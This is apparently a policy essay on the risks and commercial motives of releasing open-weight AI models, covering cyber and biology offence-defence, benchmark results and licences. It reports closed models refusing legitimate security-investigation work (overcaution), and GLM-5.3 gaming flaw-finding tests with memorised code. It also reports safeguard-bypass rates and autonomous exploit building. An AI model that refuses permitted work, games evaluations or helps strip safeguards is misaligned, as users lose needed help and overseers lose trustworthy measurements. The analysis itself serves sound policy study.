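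The argument is strongest for a developer whose model is no better than what people can already download. It is weaker for the leading developers, because open models have taken roughly three to seven months to match their abilities. It also relies on a forecast that rivals will publish, which is convenient for any company that wants to publish its own model. Rivals sometimes wait. Meta kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026, and Z.ai had vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. If every laboratory publishes because it expects the others to, the forecast becomes self-fulfilling. A published model also gives slower rivals something to build on, which can speed up their own releases.

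The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg identified a further problem they call the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning groups can each take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic group decides for all. Suppose ten laboratories have similar dangerous models, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With three laboratories it is 27%. Laboratories that use similar tests will tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures, but the risk still grows with the number of laboratories.

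Supporters of release can use this arithmetic too, since it suggests that someone will probably publish eventually. But it also gives each laboratory a reason to distrust its own judgement. If nine others have examined similar models and held them back, the tenth should suspect that it has missed something. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups in this position give weight to the judgement of the others. To do that, competing companies would first need a way to share their test results.

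### Which attackers gain

An average figure for marginal risk can hide large differences between attackers. A state with its own scientists, hackers and computing centres may gain almost nothing from a published model. A novice has more to learn from it, but may lack the money, equipment or patience to use what they learn. The people who gain most may be those with intermediate skill, who can act on good advice but still need it.

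The number of people in each group also matters. Suppose a release raises the chance of a successful attack from 10% to 11% for each of ten expert teams, and from zero to 0.01% for each of 10,000 novices. The expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.1 because of the experts and by 1 because of the novices. A study could easily miss an increase of 0.01 percentage points per novice and find no measurable benefit for a typical novice.

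Zhang proposes that evaluators describe the attacker they have in mind before they run their tests. The description covers six attributes, each divided into four or five levels. Two of his examples show how much attackers can differ:

| Attribute | Lone graduate researcher | Criminal group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Can run their own model | Can build tools around a model |
| Knowledge of the field | Educated in microbiology | Knows the basic concepts |
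| Organisation | Works alone | Small group, informal leadership |
| Equipment | Shared university laboratory | Own dedicated systems |
| Money | Under $1,000 | $50,000 to $1 million |
| Time | One to six months | One day to a week |

A researcher who already knows the science gains little from a model that answers textbook questions. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps trained biologists plan and organise the work. Criminals who have tools and money but don't know their target need a different test, so evaluators should measure how much faster the model lets them research it. If evaluators described both only as "moderately capable", they might run the same tests for each.

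Zhang's levels still leave room for judgement. His table lists the researcher as able to run their own model, but his description mentions little experience beyond consumer apps. The difference matters for open weights because the researcher's skill determines whether they could use a downloaded model without help.

Novices may not need to remove a model's safeguards themselves. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups, and point out that ordinary users can download a copy whose safeguards a professional team has stripped. Because one capable team is enough to change what novices can get, it made sense for Wallace and colleagues to give their imagined attacker a million-dollar budget, even though the threshold they were concerned with is about helping novices.

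The differences between attackers also make it hard to compare developers' results, because two companies can both report a small marginal risk while assuming different attackers. Zhang surveyed the published safety policies of twelve developers in April 2026 and found that Magic, an American start-up, described its attacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions, although they are the ones that can't correct a wrong guess about attackers after release.

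## Attack and defence in cybersecurity and biology

A published model reaches defenders as well as attackers. A hospital's security team can download the same weights as a criminal group and look for the same weak points. The fourth premise of the case for a split is that releasing a frontier model adds serious risk that defenders cannot offset, even with access to the same model.

### What decides who gains

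The offence-defence balance describes how far a technology helps attackers compared with the people they attack. For an open release, it splits marginal risk into two parts that pull in opposite directions:

marginal risk = harm from attacks that the release makes possible − harm that defenders prevent by using the model

Defenders offset the risk of an open release if they use the model to prevent at least as much harm as attackers use it to cause. That depends mainly on how fast defenders can act on a discovery, how widely a fix spreads and how much damage a single successful attack does.

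Suppose a new model quickly finds 100 serious flaws in a popular program, and defenders get the model four months before attackers do. If the program's maintainers can check and repair 20 flaws a month, 20 will remain when attackers get the model, but if they can repair only five a month, 80 will remain. A model that finds flaws faster would change neither number, because the delay comes from checking and repairing them.

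A repair also has to reach the machines that need it. Browsers usually update themselves within days, but a small office may never update its router. And an attacker may need only one flaw that everyone else missed. A defence that fails once in 100 times is acceptable against credit-card theft but not against pandemics.

### Amodei's reply to the July letter

In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei responded to the industry letter defending open weights. He understands the signatories to be claiming that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants rigorous tests before release to settle such questions.

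In biology, for example, he worries that capable models could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

Outsiders learn a lot about safeguards from open weights, as the research on refusal showed, and this supports the case for releasing models openly. *Media Monitor* reports that some experts compare open models to Linux, the open-source operating system, whose flaws a large community finds and repairs. The comparison is weaker for repairs, because people who run Linux want the repaired version, but someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has no reason to replace it with a safer one.

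Amodei also agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. He denied that Anthropic had ever asked for a ban on open weights, though some people had accused it of wanting one to protect its business. US officials were reportedly considering barring American companies from using Chinese open models. Amodei replied that this would do nothing about misuse, since the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

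He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. Such a government could keep the model secret, so rules on open release wouldn't stop it. He would instead restrict sales of advanced chips to China and act against large-scale distillation of American models.

To counter misuse, which he ranks second, he proposes mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He says the tests would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate to prevent biological weapons because it has the same interest in doing so.

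Anthropic loses customers when open models improve, so Amodei has a commercial reason to stress their dangers. Many of the signatories profit from open models, so they have a reason to play down those dangers. Both sides have made claims about cybersecurity that outsiders have since been able to test.

### How open models do in cyber tests

Much of the evidence comes from ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The tester shows the model each flaw, and the model tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The score reflects how much control the exploits give an attacker. The worst outcome, arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine.

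Government institutes ran the test on several models. Z.ai ran it on its own GLM-5.3 and on two closed rivals, with results that *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports:

| Model | Weights | Score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21% | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 41% | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | 54% | Z.ai |
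| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | CAISI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 77% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Closed | 78% | Z.ai |

Gaps of a few points mean little, since each tester set up the test differently. GLM-5.2, for instance, scored 24% in a later government run. But the rise from GLM-5.2 in June to GLM-5.3 in August is far too large to be explained by differences in setup.

**GLM-5.2.** CAISI also gave GLM-5.2 a set of difficult hacking puzzles, and it solved 39% of them, compared with 70% for GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, but none of its ten ExploitBench tasks, which look like ordinary security work. CAISI doesn't sell models, but it is part of a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival.

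In the joint British and American test in July, Kimi K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. UK AISI and CAISI also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished it six and seven times.

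The institutes concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it initial access. Their simulated network had no staff defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder.

They also switched off the American models' outer safeguards, such as request filters, for the tests. This is the right way to compare ability, but it understates what an ordinary criminal gains from an open release, because the closed models on sale keep those safeguards.

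Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back its weights for two weeks of safety tests. It reported a score of 54% on ExploitBench, more than double its figure for GLM-5.2, after keeping the same base model and improving only the post-training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took the K3 results as a sign that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat. That was a fair reading for K3, but it gives little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

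Compared with Mythos 5, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 did better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in source code, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for its model, just above the 83.8% for Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported that in a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Nobody had independently verified these results when Baptista and Chen wrote.

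A model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them should favour defenders, who can often repair a flaw without building an attack. But that advantage was shrinking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, its skill at exploiting them grew more than Z.ai had intended. A developer that wants to release a purely defensive model may therefore end up with one that can also exploit flaws.

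The security firm Irregular, which has a business interest in demand for this kind of testing, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 attack scenarios modelled on real incidents. The model completed three at least once and refused none. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports that OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, although the tests weren't identical.

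Irregular also found a reason to distrust scores for finding flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), GLM-5.3 used code memorised from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model trained on both the flawed and the original version of a program can spot the difference without much skill at security. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the finding doesn't obviously change how the models rank, but all of them may be worse at discovery than their scores suggest.

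### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on unpublished flaws, which the model could not have memorised. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, argue that the model is strong at building complete exploits without help, and that Z.ai released it without meaningful safeguards. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. These counts can't be compared with the institutes' 20 of 41, because the teams ran and counted the test differently.

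In another experiment, a researcher worked with GLM-5.3 for less than an hour in total over a day. The model found several unknown flaws in a browser and built a working exploit from them. Fasano and colleagues reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. This took eight hours, $20.40 and only 20 minutes of a person's time.

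Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. The 100% figure comes from a copy of GLM-5.3 that they had altered to remove its refusals. Users can't alter Claude in that way, so part of the difference comes from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights rather than from careless training. Other developers published altered copies of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

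Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of a cheaper competitor. Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, notes its commercial interest and planned stock-market listing, and also that GLM-5.3 takes a lot of computing power to run. The objection about computing power is weaker than it looks, because anyone can rent access to the model. The $20.40 was the price of renting the Flash version.

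Evidence from other organisations weakens the first objection. CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September, twelve days before Anthropic published. As Kumari reports, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and put it about four months behind the American frontier, which included models that only vetted users could access. Z.ai's own scores also place GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview. The evidence on ability is thus consistent across three organisations with different interests. The claim that this ability significantly strengthens criminals is harder to check, because it depends on what criminals lacked before and on what defenders do next.

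### Can defenders keep up?

Z.ai says its models have helped defenders on a large scale. It published a list of more than 2,400 security flaws that its GLM models had found, over 1,000 of them critical or serious, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Some were in the core of Linux and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai calls open models an "open shield" and offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

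These are Z.ai's own counts. They are better evidence for the value of capable models than for that of open weights, because Z.ai published the ledger two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview closed but gave selected defenders access, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Maintainers who want Z.ai to scan their project don't need the weights either.

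Open weights help some defenders whom closed developers serve badly. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July because closed models refused to help it investigate an attack. Price matters too, since volunteers maintain much of the software that everyone relies on. AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. Criminals benefit from the lower price too, but a maintainer without a budget may otherwise have no model to use.

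Neither the ledger nor Anthropic's count shows how many machines are safer. Someone has to check each report, write the repair and get users to install it. In an example from noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), 759 crashes led to only nine confirmed, previously unknown flaws. An attacker can stop after finding one useful flaw, while a maintainer has to sort through all 759 crashes. Models can do some of the sorting, and a good model might speed up repairs as much as discovery, but a factory still has to be willing to shut down its machines to install an update.

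GLM-5.3-Flash's eight-hour exploit shows why that matters. When a company announces a flaw so that customers will install the fix, it also tells attackers where to look. If a cheap model needs only hours to turn the announcement into a working exploit, a customer who installs updates once a month is unprotected for most of that month. Chrome, which updates itself, copes well with this, but old hospital equipment doesn't.

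Open weights also let attackers work in secret. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (joshuasaxe181906) argues that skilled attackers held back from using closed models because the developer could see their methods and targets. GLM-5.2 was the first open model widely considered capable of long tasks, so it let them carry out such tasks unobserved.

This argument is difficult to test because attackers who hold back leave no trace. But Bengio and colleagues describe security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-linked groups using AI in their operations. The companies could often discover this only because they monitored their own models, so such evidence will become scarcer as attackers move to downloaded models, even if attacks increase. In August, according to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found open-source AI agents in an automated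 attack on Taiwan's government.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned after GLM-5.3's launch that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but recent test results partly support the warning. K3 couldn't fully exploit any of the 41 flaws in July, and GLM-5.3 could exploit some of them a month later.

In cybersecurity, defenders can offset the risk of an open release for software that its makers fix quickly and that updates automatically, particularly if defenders had a strong closed model some months before attackers had an open one. They mostly can't offset it for equipment that nobody updates, even though the release gives them the model too.

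### What novices gain in biology

There is much less evidence on biology, partly because researchers can't safely test whether someone could make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the models did help.

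AI models clearly help novices answer biosecurity questions, but laboratory work takes practice with equipment and a feel for when something has gone wrong, which people don't easily learn from text.

Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted the same harmless laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. Some could use leading AI models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

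That result is only partly reassuring about the models of mid-2025. About four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also averaged over ordinary volunteers, and a determined person with months to spend, or with some training, might gain more.

GPT-5.2 came out months after Hong and colleagues' trial, and CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which people can now download, to be about as capable overall. GLM-5.2 is therefore probably stronger than the models they tested, but nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026.

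We do not know how much GLM-5.2 would help someone in a laboratory if its refusals were removed, and refusal tests are of little use in estimating this. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. But it did not measure whether the answers were correct, and a detailed wrong answer could even hold a novice back.

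The assessments of K3 and GLM-5.3 that the government institutes and Anthropic published covered only cybersecurity. GLM-5.3's biological ability may not have risen as fast as its hacking ability. Its extra training was mainly in programming and security, and its scientific knowledge seems to have barely improved. On the same graduate-level science test, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% when CAISI tested it, and GLM-5.3 scored 91.7%.

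### Why treatments lag behind a threat

If someone released a dangerous virus, defenders couldn't send out a fix overnight. They would have to notice the outbreak, identify the virus, design a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and give it to billions of people. AI could shorten the design stage considerably, but researchers running trials would still have to wait to see how people's bodies respond, and factories and clinics take time to set up.

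Amodei's example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up vaccines against COVID-19. Scientists had the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators first authorised tested vaccines that December. This was unusually fast, but the virus had already spread around the world, and vaccinating most people took much longer. Health workers also have to deliver each dose, whereas a virus spreads from person to person on its own.

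Computer attacks can spread by themselves, as pathogens do. But companies can disconnect machines and restore their files from backups, whereas deaths from a pandemic are irreversible.

A good reply to Amodei is that attackers face more obstacles in biology before they can do any harm. They need materials, equipment and manual skill, as the low success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial suggest. Companies that make DNA to order can check who is buying what, and governments can watch for unusual outbreaks. Better ventilation and protective masks also work against viruses that nobody has identified yet. Amodei's scenario assumes that models will become good enough to get someone past the practical obstacles with widely available materials, and no published trial has shown a model doing that.

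Even so, publishing the weights does little to strengthen these defences. Vaccine developers and public health agencies are few enough that the model's developer could identify them and give them access to a closed model. Their delays come mostly from trials and manufacturing, which open weights don't speed up. The claim that defenders cannot offset the risk is therefore plausible in biology, provided that the model would help an attacker succeed.

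### Whether one release rule can suit both

Defenders in cybersecurity include almost everyone who writes or runs software. An AI developer could not vet them all, so keeping a model closed leaves many without its help. In biology, an AI developer could restrict dangerous knowledge to a small group with much less harm to defence.

Delaying open release also helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. If a strong hacking model stays closed for four months, maintainers have time to repair flaws that it would have found. Vaccine developers can do almost nothing with a four-month delay to a model that can help someone design a new virus, because they don't know which virus to prepare for. That delay helps only if governments use it to strengthen defences that work against any virus, which usually takes years.

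Amodei's proposal to test every sufficiently capable model before release could cover both domains, but each would need its own limit and waiting period. Under sensible rules, release would depend on whether defenders have had time to use the new ability in the case of hacking, and on whether the model can get an attacker past the practical obstacles in the case of biology. If a model can do that, the developer shouldn't publish it just because a few months have passed.

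Releasing a model's weights releases both its hacking and biology abilities, so the model has to pass the tests for both. GLM-5.3's hacking skill jumped while its scientific knowledge hardly changed, so a developer that judged it by a general score, or by biology alone, would have missed the reason for concern. Filtering the training data may help with a model that fails only on biology, while a model that fails only on hacking may become safer to publish as people repair the flaws it finds.

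## What companies gain by opening one model and selling another

A release rule works only if developers follow it, so the last premise of the case for a split is that they can tell in advance whether a model should be open or closed, and will act on that judgment. Google and OpenAI publish small models and keep their strongest ones closed, which seems to support the premise, though a company that cared only about profit might well do the same.

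### Giving away one product to sell another

Publishing a model brings in no money directly. RedMonk reports that Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

Companies that give models away usually sell something else that becomes more valuable when people use the models. Nvidia sells chips, which anyone running a downloaded model needs. IBM publishes its small Granite models and sells consulting and software to the companies that build on them. Alibaba and Google rent out computers, so a popular model can bring customers to their cloud businesses. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* adds that Nvidia does better when many small builders everywhere need chips than when a handful of closed laboratories buy them.

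Meta earns its money from advertising. In *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026), an analyst at the research firm Futurum points out that every large developer has already paid for its training, so the relevant cost of publishing a model is the revenue the company gives up. He thinks Meta gave up almost nothing by publishing Muse Glimmer, because it was unlikely to sell much access to a 30-billion-weight model when Google, Alibaba and Mistral give away similar ones. Meta also saves money whenever Glimmer runs on a customer's own machine. A company that depends on selling access would lose far more by publishing a model its customers pay for.

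Meta does lose data by releasing a model openly, because it can't see how people use the copies they download. It values this data enough to offer a steep discount to customers who let it train on their requests and the model's answers. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* page lists the discounted version of Meta's larger model at $0.10 per million tokens of input and $0.20 per million of output. In *The Ads Model Reimagines AI APIs*, the investor Tunguz puts the discount at $1.24 per million tokens and compares the deal to advertising, in which people also get a cheap service in exchange for data.

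### Why followers open and leaders don't

A company whose model is clearly second best can't charge much for it, so it gives up little by publishing it. Doing so may also take customers from the leader, which then has to compete with a free model. The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that some people suspected Meta of this because it had come late to AI. When Meta returned to open models in August 2026, Fortune (2026) suggested that it was trying to regain momentum after falling short of OpenAI and Anthropic. That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta at first kept Muse Spark closed, even though it was one of the models that fell short.

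The leader has the opposite problem, because publishing its weights lets rivals undercut it. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training and expects to sell 500 trillion tokens, which works out to $2 per million tokens. If running the model costs another $2 per million, the developer must charge at least $4 to break even. If it publishes the weights, a rival host with the same running costs can profit at $2.50 because it didn't pay for the training.

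Actual prices show some of this pressure. In a separate post, Tunguz (2026) compared prices in July 2026, assuming nine input tokens for every output token. The median open-weight frontier model cost about 15% less than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about 90% less. According to RedMonk, Kimi K3 costs roughly half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, which RedMonk considers comparable, and a third as much as the stronger Fable 5. The 15% figure suggests that a large open model needn't be very cheap, partly because it is expensive to run.

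A developer can also use the licence to stop other hosts from undercutting it. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* describes the terms that Meta set for Muse Spark Open in October 2026. Anyone may run the model, fine-tune it or distil smaller models from it. But a business whose group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months must sign a separate agreement with Meta before it sells access to the model. Moonshot's licence for K3 uses the same figure. Other models show how the terms vary with size:

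| Model | Weights | Special terms for large companies that sell access |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8, small version | 27 billion | None |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | None |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | None |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | Separate agreement above $20 million |
| Qwen 3.8, large version | 2.4 trillion | Commercial restrictions |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Separate agreement above $20 million |

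Meta and Alibaba attach stricter terms to the larger model, as one would expect if they were protecting revenue. The revenue rule does little to prevent misuse, because it restricts large hosting companies, which can monitor their customers, while a criminal group can download the same file for free. Moonshot tightened its terms between K2 and K3, as its models came closer to the frontier and it had more to sell. DeepSeek is an exception, since it lets any host compete with it on price.

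Executives' statements have also tended to change with their companies' fortunes. In 2023, when OpenAI had the leading model, its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, predicted that everyone would soon find it obvious that "open-sourcing AI is just not wise" (Fortune, 2023). In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Reddit users that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source. OpenAI announced plans for an open model that spring, as Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek were gaining in popularity (PYMNTS, *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*).

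Zuckerberg moved away from openness that year, writing in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". A year later he was again arguing for openness. These shifts don't prove that anyone was insincere, since the models changed as well as the market, and Sutskever and Altman may have disagreed with each other. But it is hard to find a leading company that adopted openness when it had the most to lose from it.

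### Why Chinese laboratories publish their best models

Chinese developers have a further reason to publish their models' weights. American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, so they can't easily run their models for customers around the world. Once the weights are public, hosts elsewhere can run the models on their own machines. Outside developers also improve the software and make it run better on cheaper hardware. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor quoted in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), says this free help is particularly useful to a company "trying to catch or displace an incumbent".

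In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) looked for a link between American technology controls and openness. They counted how often programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, made their own copies of projects related to language models. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States.

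The effect is modest, and Jin and colleagues present it as an association, not proof of cause. Copying code is also a different decision from publishing a model. China's government had promoted open-source software before the controls, so chip shortages may have strengthened an existing policy. Jin and colleagues found three aims in Chinese policy documents: attracting developers, shaping technical standards and depending less on foreign technology. RedMonk also cites an $8 billion national fund that helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which makes it easier for them to give models away.

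If the aim of releasing Chinese models openly is to get foreigners to use them, the strategy is working. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open-weight language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American ones 723 million times and European ones 163 million times, which gives China 56% of the total. China had overtaken the United States only the previous summer.

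Download counts are a rough measure of use, because automated tests may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company that serves millions of people may download a large one once. About 75% of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. But Chinese models also lead on other measures. On OpenRouter, they handled 72.7% of the open-model tokens in January 2026. Among research papers that used a single family of models, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that Chinese families made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices.

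It is less clear how much influence this gives China. A government can cut foreigners off from a closed model, as the United States did with Fable 5, but nobody can withdraw a Qwen model that a company has already downloaded. Any influence has to come from habits, technical standards and users' desire for the next version. Jin and colleagues also found that American patents almost never mention Chinese models. They think this understates commercial use, because researchers at American companies work with the models and lawyers may prefer to leave them out of patents.

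### From a free model to a paid one

A small open model can also work as a free sample. A programmer tries one on a laptop, learns to write instructions for it and builds software around its way of calling tools. When the work becomes too hard for the small model, or the laptop too slow, the easiest next step is a larger model from the same developer, because the programmer can keep much of the software. The developer can charge for access to the larger model.

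RedMonk similarly argues that customers become more attached to IBM when they build on Granite rather than another company's model. Financial Express calls open weights a "developer magnet" for Meta. If open models do attract customers this way, the split is a sales strategy, since the free model has to be good enough to draw people in and weak enough that some of them will pay for a better one.

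Neither source shows how many users move from a company's open model to the one it sells, and figures from Lambert and Brand give some reason to doubt that many do. Alibaba's Qwen had 942 million downloads by March 2026, far more than any other family, mostly because of its small models. But DeepSeek, which is known for large models, led the open models on OpenRouter in January, with 31% of their tokens. Many people evidently use one company's small model and another's large one. The comparison isn't conclusive, because some Qwen users may have gone to Alibaba's own cloud, which OpenRouter doesn't count.

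### When safety and profit recommend the same decision

A company that wants to prevent misuse has a reason to keep its strongest model closed, and so does a company that wants to charge for it. Either might publish a small model, the first because it is harmless and the second because it attracts customers. Observers therefore learn little about a company's motives from the split itself. In terms of probability:

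odds of a safety motive after the decision = odds before × (chance that a safety-minded company would decide this way ÷ chance that a profit-minded company would)

If safety-minded and profit-minded companies would both keep a frontier model closed 90% of the time, then seeing a company do so doesn't change the odds that it is safety-minded. Suppose instead that a company refuses to sell a model that customers are eager to buy, which safety-minded companies would do 30% of the time and profit-minded ones 3%. The refusal is ten times as likely from a safety-minded company, so an observer who started with even odds should now put them at ten to one in favor of the company being safety-minded. Real companies have both motives, but the same reasoning applies to which motive prevails when they conflict.

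A commercial motive doesn't make a safety claim false. Anthropic gained from warning about GLM-5.3, but the American government's testers found the model about as capable as Anthropic did. The motive matters for predicting what a company will do when caution costs it a lot of money, and the last premise of the case for a split is such a prediction.

Anthropic is the obvious company to test for self-interest, because it sells closed models and warns about open ones. In its July statement, Amodei opposed a ban on Chinese open models while acknowledging that the ban would protect American AI companies from competition. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it is weak because he supports other measures that would also help his company. Hindustan Times argues that chip controls, mandatory tests and a crackdown on distillation all favour companies that already own the computing power.

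Safety can't be Anthropic's only reason for keeping its model weights private. Amodei has praised harmless open models, but Anthropic keeps even Haiku, its line of smaller models, closed. Danger might explain this for the newest Haiku, but hardly for one that is several years old and weaker than models anyone can already download. Anthropic may also have commercial reasons, such as not wanting to help competitors, and it has no duty to give its products away.

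Companies that defend open weights in the name of freedom and competition deserve the same scrutiny. Nvidia and Microsoft, which signed the July letter, sell the chips and cloud services that open models need. OpenAI and Google also signed, although they depend on selling closed models just as Anthropic does, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Hindustan Times notes that the letter defends distillation as ordinary practice, while OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models against its terms.

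Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay has a similar gap. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in its 6,542 words and no mention of advertising. He also argues that developers should be free to train on one another's outputs, and Patience points out that Meta has a direct commercial interest in this. Zuckerberg may believe what he wrote, but Meta would have a business reason to argue for open models even if he didn't.

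### Evidence that would separate the motives

One useful sign is a capability threshold that a company publishes before it knows which of its models will cross it. A company that sets the threshold after seeing test results and estimating sales can put it wherever suits the business. The threshold has to be specific enough for outsiders to notice if the company moves it. It would be even more informative if the company also promised to openly release models that fall below it, which would require closed laboratories to give something up too.

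A decision that loses a company money is better evidence of its motives than one that profits it. A closed laboratory loses nothing by keeping a frontier model's weights private, but it does lose revenue by refusing to sell access. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Mythos Preview from the general public, citing the danger of cyberattacks. The cost is hard to estimate, because having a model that is too dangerous to sell is also good publicity. A company that praises freedom would provide comparable evidence if it published its most profitable model without restricting who else could host it, or, in Nvidia's case, if it defended open models that ran best on a rival's chips. DeepSeek gives up hosting revenue through its permissive licence, which suggests that it also values something else, though this could be influence or state support rather than openness.

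Delays in releasing weights are harder to interpret. RedMonk finds that developers used to hold back weights mainly for safety reviews and now do so mostly for commercial reasons. Chinese developers typically publish the weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model. Z.ai said it held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety tests, but its competitors usually wait about that long. A delay of several months while rivals were releasing similar models would have been stronger evidence that safety was the reason.

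A company's motive matters less when outsiders can check whether the evidence supports its decision. Patience calls the new role of Meta's independent directors in reviewing releases a meaningful concession, but wrote in August that the real test would come when they had to consider a truly frontier-class model. Reviewers from outside the company would be more independent, but they would need to see the model before release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, too late to affect the decision.

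## How developers have decided which models to open

Meta is the fullest test of whether developers can determine in advance which models to open and act on what they find. Over seven months in 2026, it kept a strong model closed, opened a small one, and then opened a later version of the strong one. It also published rules for such decisions, along with some of its test results.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

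Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April as the model behind its Meta AI assistant. It gave only a few partners access to the programming interface, in a private preview. This made Spark even more proprietary than rivals' paid models, according to Fortune (2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

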